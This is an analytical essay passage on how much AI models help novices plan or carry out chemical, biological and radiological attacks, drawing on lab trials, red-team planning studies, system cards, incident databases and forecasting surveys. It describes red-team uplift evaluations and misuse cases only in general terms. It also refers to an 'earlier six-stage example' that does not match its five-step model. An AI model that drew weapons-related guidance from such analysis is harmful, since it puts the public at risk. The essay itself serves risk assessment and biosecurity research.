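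Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, where a figure below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They put the probability that AI had helped at 85.5 percent. Because they had not planned this analysis, it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

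The model estimated a gain of 1.42 on each task but only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial therefore gives no support for multiplying the gains over a long project, which would predict about 2.9 for three tasks.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On the easiest core task, heavy users of AI did not do significantly better than light users.

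### What the trial could and could not detect

Active Site's researchers had assumed that far more people would finish. The subject specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) in a companion survey had assumed the same.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
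| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate. They overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them, much as earlier experts had overestimated the ability of terrorists.

The low completion rates also made the trial less informative. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, which means nine or ten people in the AI group instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of that size, was only 36 percent. If AI had tripled the odds, the power would have been 73 percent.

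The main result is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the researchers had planned for, in which about 31 people with AI would have finished. It is weak evidence against a doubling of the completion rate, because the 95 percent interval for the main comparison alone runs from a fall of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold rise.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to acquire materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. Even the nine who completed the core tasks therefore did not show that they could manage this integration, which held back many earlier programmes. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) caution in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting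 such tests, that no single study can answer every question about a threat, and that AI's effect on learning may depend on how long people have to learn.

In the group without AI, five beginners completed the core tasks using only the internet. More than half of the group succeeded at the easiest one. The researchers had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, so tacit knowledge was evidently less of an obstacle there than they had thought.

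### Wrong advice before the hands-on work

Some people read the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others thought the mid-2025 models were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, looked for an explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

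One core task required participants to make certain choices before they did anything by hand. Those choices took no laboratory skill, so AI should have helped with them. In the original analysis, 56 of the AI users appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed, which suggested that most of the 56 had failed at the practical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several options, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded. So 27 of the 44 people who seemed to have failed at the laboratory bench had already made their mistake before they got there. The models had often given them incorrect advice.

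The 41 percent may overestimate how often beginners in general would succeed. People who made the right choices despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest, and might have been more skilled with their hands too. Even so, 17 of the 29 failed, so practical skill remained an obstacle. The reanalysis covers only the people who had AI, and the group without it did at least as well on this task.

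Even so, the finding changes how to interpret the trial, because a newer model can fix bad advice but not a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That forecast is reasonable, but they tested the new models on the old questions rather than with new beginners.

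### Tests on a computer

The results look very different when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI.

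Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts who had used only the internet were available for four of the eight problem sets, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three of them. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The sample was also small, and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

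The contrast with the Active Site trial is more likely due to the type of task than to better models, because participants in both studies used much the same models from 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws this conclusion and suggests that AI may help people much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

But the step where so many people at Active Site failed was also digital. A test question states the problem clearly, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and which details to supply. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of the same difficulty. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were either not using the models well or overruling correct answers. If that is the problem, uplift could grow as people get more practice with AI, even if the models stay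 the same.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Active Site trial found no sign that earlier experience changed the benefit from AI, but nearly all its participants were close to beginners, so it was poorly suited to testing this. If people with some training do gain more, trials with novices underestimate AI's effect on the people already closest to being dangerous.

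### Plans that nobody carried out

Because volunteers cannot carry out a real attack, researchers can ask them to plan one and have specialists judge the plan. In an early study, RAND gave some of 15 teams access to models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between the teams with and without access in how workable their plans for biological attacks were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger study at Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

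The study had 527 participants, most of whom had taken a relevant college course but none of whom was an expert. For each kind of weapon, one group planned with an unreleased AI model, another with only the internet, and a third without AI on the first day, then revised the plan with AI on the second. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism or security then rated each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed.

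Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people began with AI and when they used it for revision. This strict rule makes false positives less likely, but with only about 45 people in each group, a modest gain could easily fail to meet it.

Only the radiological plans met the test. Amazon then retrained the model and changed its filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the limit in follow-up tests. The specialists rated the AI's instructions as expert-level in 19 percent of the biological plans and 69 percent of the chemical ones, but neither kind showed material uplift, so expert-level instructions apparently did not enable novices to plan like experts.

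The importance of the radiological result also depends on why nobody has ever set off a dirty bomb. A better plan might make a difference if the planning has put would-be attackers off, but it will not make much difference if they have avoided dirty bombs because they prefer other weapons.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that specialists' ratings are predictions about plans that nobody will carry out. Such specialists have often overestimated what attackers could do. Comparing plans made with and without AI removes part of this bias, because a specialist who rates every plan too generously will still rate the better ones higher. But nobody can tell from the ratings how many plans in either group would have worked.

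### What the developers conclude

AI companies publish "system cards", which describe the tests they ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, considers whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The summary states that it could, but the detailed discussion calls this "difficult to say with full confidence" and explains that Anthropic treats the model as having the capability as a precaution.

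The company's tests also leave the answer uncertain. On a written test of practical virology, the model scored 0.58, while experts had averaged 0.221. Biology specialists who tried to misuse it rated its uplift at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. But the model made errors, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. A complete novice might therefore get much less out of the model than its test scores suggest.

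OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports a direct test of tacit knowledge. Scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used, introduced realistic mistakes and asked Astra what had gone wrong. It answered 48.4 percent of the questions correctly, above the threshold of 36.4 percent, which was the score of a strong expert. Astra fell short of the provisional thresholds on all four of OpenAI's current tests of more advanced biological design.

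Astra's score is impressive, but a written test can only cover knowledge that someone has put into words, even if many experts had never written it down. The test cannot measure whether a beginner could recognise a problem at the bench, describe it accurately and fix it.

Both companies tested versions of their models with some safeguards removed to see what the models could do, but the public gets more restricted versions. Anthropic explains in its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that it can offer Fable to everyone because of biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A judgement that a model could help a novice therefore doesn't mean that the released product will.

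Another developer drew a firmer conclusion from much less evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), also from November, describes a small trial of whether its Beam model gave novices more help than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a virus. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data included an extreme outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but a small trial that fails to find a difference between two models cannot show that neither of them helps. The laboratory trials that the company has begun for more capable models should be more informative.

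Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using the models of 2026, and the little public information about real misuse is no substitute for one. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people might have been using Claude in support of biological weapons. Two of the cases involved researchers studying dangerous viruses, and the company associated the cases with state actors, not with beginners working alone.

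### Whether tacit knowledge is a safeguard

In October 2026, SecureBio scientists published the most direct challenge to the view that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps novices from causing harm. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard.

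Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are common, citing the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international synthetic biology competition each year. Most of these people had teachers, so the figures are better evidence that beginners can learn the skills than that they can learn them alone. If so many people already have all the laboratory skill an attack requires, attacks must be rare either because hardly any of these people want to carry one out or because the parts of the task beyond basic laboratory work are harder than the argument implies.

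Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the old weapons programmes, had already set out the opposing case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that AI instructions, however detailed, are only written knowledge, and that a novice cannot tell when they are wrong or adapt them to local conditions. She cites a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce an anthrax weapon, despite having received samples and extensive instructions. It succeeded only after scientists from the institute that designed the weapon came to work alongside its staff. She also objects that most assessments cover only the first stage of development and miss the difficulty of making all the stages work together.

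Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people acquire laboratory skill through hands-on mentoring, which reading cannot replace. Brent and McKelvey (2025), however, contend in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who, acting alone and despite his inexperience, carried out difficult chemical work to make an explosive. But Aum Shinrikyo's record suggests that success in chemistry is little evidence of ability in biology.

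Much of this disagreement is about what an attacker has to achieve. The Soviet plant was making a military weapon in quantity, so its troubles are weak evidence about someone who would settle for far less. Jia and colleagues consider this less ambitious attacker, but their claim that basic skills are enough is difficult to check in public, because the details that would prove it could also help an attacker.

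The Active Site evidence partly supports both sides. Beginners did follow wrong advice without noticing, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect, and very few completed all the core tasks. But many learned one supposedly tacit skill within weeks, and better models have since corrected some of the bad advice. Her objection about errors will therefore weaken as models improve. No trial has tested her objection about integration, because none has asked novices to complete a whole project. SecureBio itself, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, called the share of a scientist's expertise that is truly tacit "an important empirical question".

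The question might matter less if machines do the practical work themselves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. A person can use it without the skills the experiments require. This resembles the case of drones, which spread once companies had built the expertise into a product. But AutoDNA still needed experts to build it, prepare its supplies and intervene when equipment failed, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. Turner notes that the work does not establish that a novice could use such a laboratory for anything dangerous.

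## What the record implies for estimates of AI misuse

Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only how much AI helps volunteers with harmless tasks. Estimating how many attacks AI might cause also requires knowing how many people attempt them and how often they succeed. Most of the evidence on both dates from before capable AI models existed.

### Attempts and outcomes since 1990

The University of Maryland database that Binder describes lists 593 CBRN events from 1990 to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempts. The events caused at least 546 deaths, or about 16 a year. Individuals (14.2 percent of events) and small cells (7.8 percent) together account for about 130 events, or between three and four a year worldwide.

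Most of the attacks killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. Binder counts 65 deadly attacks out of 284, which is 22.9 percent, although the published summary prints 31.3 percent beside that count. Another 28 attacks have too little public information to count the deaths, so the true share could be as high as a third.

These totals do not separate the few large attacks from the many small ones. An older version of the database, introduced in *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) with 517 events from 1990 to 2017, is more helpful here. Gupta and colleagues, who ran Amazon's study of attack plans, used it to work out how often real plots had succeeded, excluding vague plots and cases in which people only meant to make threats.

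| Type of weapon | Plots to release it | Plots in which someone used it | Plots that caused 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 |

About 3 percent of the chemical plots ended in a mass-casualty attack. None of the biological plots did, although four caused at least ten casualties each. The biological count would not be zero if it began in 1984, because it would then include the Rajneeshee attack, which made 751 people ill.

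The same figures can be used to check the specialists' ratings in Amazon's study. On average, the technical specialists gave the AI-assisted chemical plans an 11 percent chance of releasing the chemical as intended and the same chance of causing mass casualties. They evidently thought that almost any successful release would harm 100 people. In the database, only 11 of the 214 uses (5 percent) harmed that many. The comparison is rough, because participants in the study were told to aim for 100 casualties and many real attackers had smaller aims. But the specialists were far more pessimistic about the effects of a release than the record suggests.

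Plots by lone actors have led to attacks slightly more often than plots by organisations. Lauren Pinson's team analysed 458 events up to 2011, and START reports that 51 percent of those involving lone actors and cells resulted in an attack, compared with 42 percent of those involving formal organisations. One likely reason is that lone actors attempted cruder and smaller attacks, as Ackerman and Pinson found. Another is that an individual who gives up may leave no trace, whereas an organisation's abandoned plans can come to light when the police arrest a member.

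### What the counts miss

The main database leaves out crimes with no ideological motive, and lone actors have done much of their harm in such crimes. Binder describes a smaller database of 71 criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Individuals were responsible for 87.3 percent of them. The events killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180, more than half as many injuries as the main database records over 35 years.

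A third database lists 541 known perpetrators, some from as far back as 1932. Twelve of them acted alone and each killed at least five people, 203 in total. All twelve were criminals with no ideological motive, and only one had an advanced education, as far as Binder's team could tell. This counts against the view that a lack of expertise holds lone actors back. The deadliest mostly had little expertise, and learning chemistry from a model might not have made them any more dangerous. The record is less reassuring about much larger attacks, which probably do require expertise.

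All three databases rely on public sources. The United States accounts for about a fifth of the events and a third of the known perpetrators in the main database, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts. Other countries have presumably had cases that nobody outside their governments has counted.

People who give up on a CBRN attack are also hard to count. Binder knows of 32 abandoned plots, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. He thinks many successful bombers and gunmen may have first considered a CBRN attack without anyone finding out.

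AI companies may be able to see attempts earlier. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that in the five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. No earlier database would have recorded such conversations. But hiding one's country is weak evidence of a plot, and it would be wrong to count these cases as attacks.

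Because of these gaps, the record probably understates the number of attempts and overstates the share that succeeded. An attack with hundreds of victims would be hard to miss, but a failed attempt at home may never be discovered. The count of large attacks should therefore be about right. The unrecorded failures still matter for forecasts of AI misuse, because the people who gave up for lack of skill are the ones a capable model could help most.

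### What "none so far" allows

There is no public record of a terrorist killing or injuring 100 people with a biological weapon between 1990 and 2024. This does not mean that the risk was close to zero. Suppose that the chance of such an attack was the same every year, *p*, and that the years were independent. The chance of 35 years without one is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 35 times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set that chance at 5 percent:

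$$(1-p)^{35} = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{35} \approx 0.09$$

Under the rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* tries, the record is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A record of 35 years without an attack is therefore compatible with a yearly rate of up to about 9 percent, at which an attack would be more likely than not within eight years. It is also compatible with a rate of one in a million. The rule gives an upper limit, and people who quote it as an estimate of the risk are misusing it.

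None of 89 biological plots caused 100 casualties, so by the same rule of three their success rate could have been as high as 3/89, or 3.4 percent. The rate for chemical plots was 2.8 percent. If biological plots had been as likely to succeed as chemical ones, there would still have been about an 8 percent chance of no successes in 89. The counts therefore suggest, but do not establish, that large biological attacks are harder than chemical ones. The experience of Aum Shinrikyo's biologists and the old state programmes is stronger evidence that they are.

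AI models have been widely available for a much shorter time, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The rule of three is too rough for so few years, but an exact calculation shows that four years without an attack are compatible with a yearly rate of up to 53 percent. The lack of an attack since 2022 is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI has raised the risk.

### Attempts multiplied by success

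A simple model helps to separate the things that AI might change. Suppose that an attack has five steps, and that an attacker has to get through all of them:

$$\text{attacks per year} = A \times s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3 \times s_4 \times s_5$$

*A* is the number of serious attempts a year, and each *s* is the chance of completing one step after completing the earlier ones. The numbers below are invented, starting with three attempts a year and a 30 percent chance at every step.

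| What changes | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average time between successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24% | 137 years |
| One step becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 0.34% | 98 years |
| One step becomes certain to succeed | 0.81% | 41 years |
| All five steps become 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 1.31% | 26 years |
| The same, with twice as many attempts | 1.31% | 13 years |

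Help with one stage of a project changes little. In the earlier six-stage example, more than 99 percent of attempts fail even when one stage is certain to succeed. Modest help with every stage does more because the gains multiply, and five 1.4-fold improvements make success about 5.4 times as likely. A model that is only a fairly good assistant throughout could therefore be more dangerous than one that completely solves a single hard problem.

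Real gains probably would not multiply like this. In the Active Site trial, people with AI seemed to do slightly better on most individual tasks, but they were no more likely than the others to complete all three core tasks. Some steps may also depend little on knowledge. A chatbot can explain physics to someone trying to build a nuclear bomb but cannot supply the fissile material, and a person who follows its advice perfectly may still confide in an undercover police officer.

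Nobody knows the starting risk, which is a larger problem. Multiplying by 5.4 gives an annual risk of about half a percent if the true chance of a mass-casualty biological attack has been 0.1 percent a year, and 27 percent if it has been 5 percent. Both starting points are compatible with 35 years without an attack, so even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave the estimate of harm uncertain by a factor of 50.

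*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a similar model with a third factor, severity. It concludes that more wars involving smaller powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly by raising the success rate. It rates the effects of AI with phrases such as "likely or probable" and "realistic possibility". These phrases accurately reflect how little anyone knows, but readers cannot multiply them, and no outcome would prove them wrong.

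### Whether history is a guide to AI

People who distrust the historical record as a guide to AI misuse point out that it comes from a period when expertise was scarce. If most attempts failed for lack of expertise, and AI now supplies that expertise, the old success rate no longer applies. The models also change faster than anyone can collect data on attacks, because only a few happen each year. Attempts could also increase even if the models help very little, because some people would try something they had previously thought impossible.

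The record is also a poor guide to rare but enormous losses. CBRN events have killed about 16 people a year on average. A 0.3 percent annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people means an average of 300 deaths a year, nearly twenty times as many. Yet 35 years would most likely pass without such an epidemic, and the average number of deaths recorded over those years would not reflect the risk.

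Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience "the Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet. They argue that AI analysts cannot list the possible disasters, let alone give each a probability, and propose that analysts systematically imagine and refine catastrophic scenarios. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and thinks it should do the same for the most severe AI risks.

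Setting an insurance price at least forces people to commit to a number, but insurers cannot check their price for an event that has never happened. This approach also risks repeating the mistake Jean Pascal Zanders saw in the forecasts after the Tokyo attack, when analysts studied what could conceivably go wrong until all of it seemed likely.

The main argument for trusting the record is that every earlier technology also seemed to be an exception. Philip Wilcox said in 1995 that the Tokyo attack had broken down a barrier. Bill Joy and Martin Rees thought the new biology would make knowledge alone enough for an individual to carry out a large attack. Each had a reason to think the old frequencies no longer applied, but large attacks by individuals did not follow.

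The record is weaker evidence against predictions of mass-casualty AI misuse by lone actors than it seems. Two of the five technologies, hacking tools and drones, did spread to individuals, as predicted. None of the five has let a lone actor cause mass deaths with the kind of weapon that forecasters had in mind, but five is a small sample. Even if the chance of such an attack had been 45 percent for each technology, independently of the others, there would have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

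AI also differs from the other five in that it is not a new weapon, which makes the record more relevant. Anyone who uses AI to build an existing weapon still faces the old obstacles, except those the model removes. The record is therefore a fair guide to how often people want to carry out such attacks and how hard it is to get controlled materials, but a poor guide to how many people will have the necessary knowledge. AI should change a great deal if lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, and much less if the main obstacle was lack of motive or materials.

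Terrorists' current use of AI mostly supports the second group. A May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center argued that many of the expected threats were still hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. The most advanced known user may be an organisation, Boko Haram. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Drones also reached armed groups before they were of much use to lone attackers. However, this evidence covers only present models, and use can grow quickly. Islamic State's drone campaign went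 from almost nothing to dozens of bombings a month within about half a year.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that is the closest modern counterpart to the Lugar survey. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that human action would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

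The survey avoids several faults of the older forecasts. It names an event, a year and a death toll, and its estimates are far lower than those of Lugar's experts or Graham Allison. It also gives separate probabilities with and without precautions, which Allison's bets lacked. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4 percent.

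The experts gave a slightly lower risk to a world in which half of all non-experts can make a virus than to one in which a model does well on a written test, though the first should be more dangerous. With only 46 experts, the difference of a quarter of a point may well be chance, but it suggests that their answers were not precise enough to distinguish one kind of AI progress from another.

The main forecast is also almost impossible to check. A year without an epidemic favours an annual risk of 0.3 percent over one of 1.5 percent by only 1.012 to 1, and about 190 such years would be needed to favour the lower figure by ten to one. If an epidemic did occur, people might disagree about its origin for years, as they have about Covid-19. The epidemic would also reveal little about lone actors, because the question does not specify who must cause it.

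The survey's forecasts about AI's performance on tests were easier to check. Most of the experts thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

They then made the opposite mistake about people, overestimating how well novices would do. For the survey that accompanied the Active Site trial, the institute asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the virologists were furthest from the result. Their median forecast was that 40 percent of the novices with AI would succeed, while the superforecasters predicted 16 percent and the true figure was 5.2 percent. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, seem to have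 underestimated its difficulty for beginners the most, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Experts who underestimate test scores and overestimate their consequences may arrive at a sensible estimate of overall risk by luck. A model has passed the test, but this does not show that the risk is now 1.5 percent. The experts tied that figure to the test because they thought a high score meant real help for attackers, and the trial is some evidence that it meant less than they supposed.

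Of the 65 forecasters in the second survey who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This small change was roughly the right response, because one trial with weaker models than today's did not justify a large one. Before the result, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference, so there was even more disagreement behind the median than behind the averages in Lugar's survey.

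Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a future trial found that five times as many novices succeeded with AI as without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7 percent, a little more than double. In the simple model above, a fivefold gain in success would multiply the number of attacks by five. The forecasters' smaller increase makes sense if they thought only a quarter to a third of the risk came from people who need such help. The rest could come from states, trained scientists and laboratory accidents, which this survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes. The forecasters expected slow progress, with 7 percent of novices succeeding with AI in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in a 2030 trial. A repeat of the trial would test those figures within months.

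The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports forecasts that four leading AI models made on September 10, 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47 percent by the end of 2030 and 6 percent by the end of 2050. A panel of human experts had given 0.3 and 2 percent. These figures cover more than misuse, because they include catastrophes that no human attacker intended. In July, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's general benchmark, but success on questions whose answers are now known is limited evidence that a model can predict something that has never happened.

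### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur. Few earlier warnings included claims that later events could prove wrong. But predictions about how an attack will happen can be tested only after one has occurred, so until then the verdict on them is *cannot be scored*.

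In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold comes from existing AI laws, so the forecasters did not choose it to suit themselves.

The threshold is much easier to reach by cost than by casualties. The 2001 anthrax letters had too few victims to qualify, but their estimated cost of more than $6 billion would be enough. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, a lone insider did this much damage more than twenty years before ChatGPT. The cost threshold also makes a cyberattack likely to be the first attack to qualify, if a terrorist carries one out. NotPetya and ILOVEYOU may each have cost billions of dollars without directly killing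 anyone.

Casper told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction excludes very little, because only an attack using a closed model with good safeguards would contradict it. After such an attack, many people would say that the safeguards must have been poor. The prediction would be much stronger if Casper defined good safeguards beforehand, for example by naming a test that the model has to pass.

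"AI-enabled" also needs a definition. Before long, almost every attacker will have asked a chatbot about something, just as almost every attacker today has used a search engine. If any use of AI counts, the first major attack could qualify even if AI contributed little to it. A stricter definition would require evidence that the attacker would probably have failed without the model. This would be hard to establish, because nobody can rerun the attack without AI, but only this definition would test whether AI had given a lone actor an ability they did not already have.
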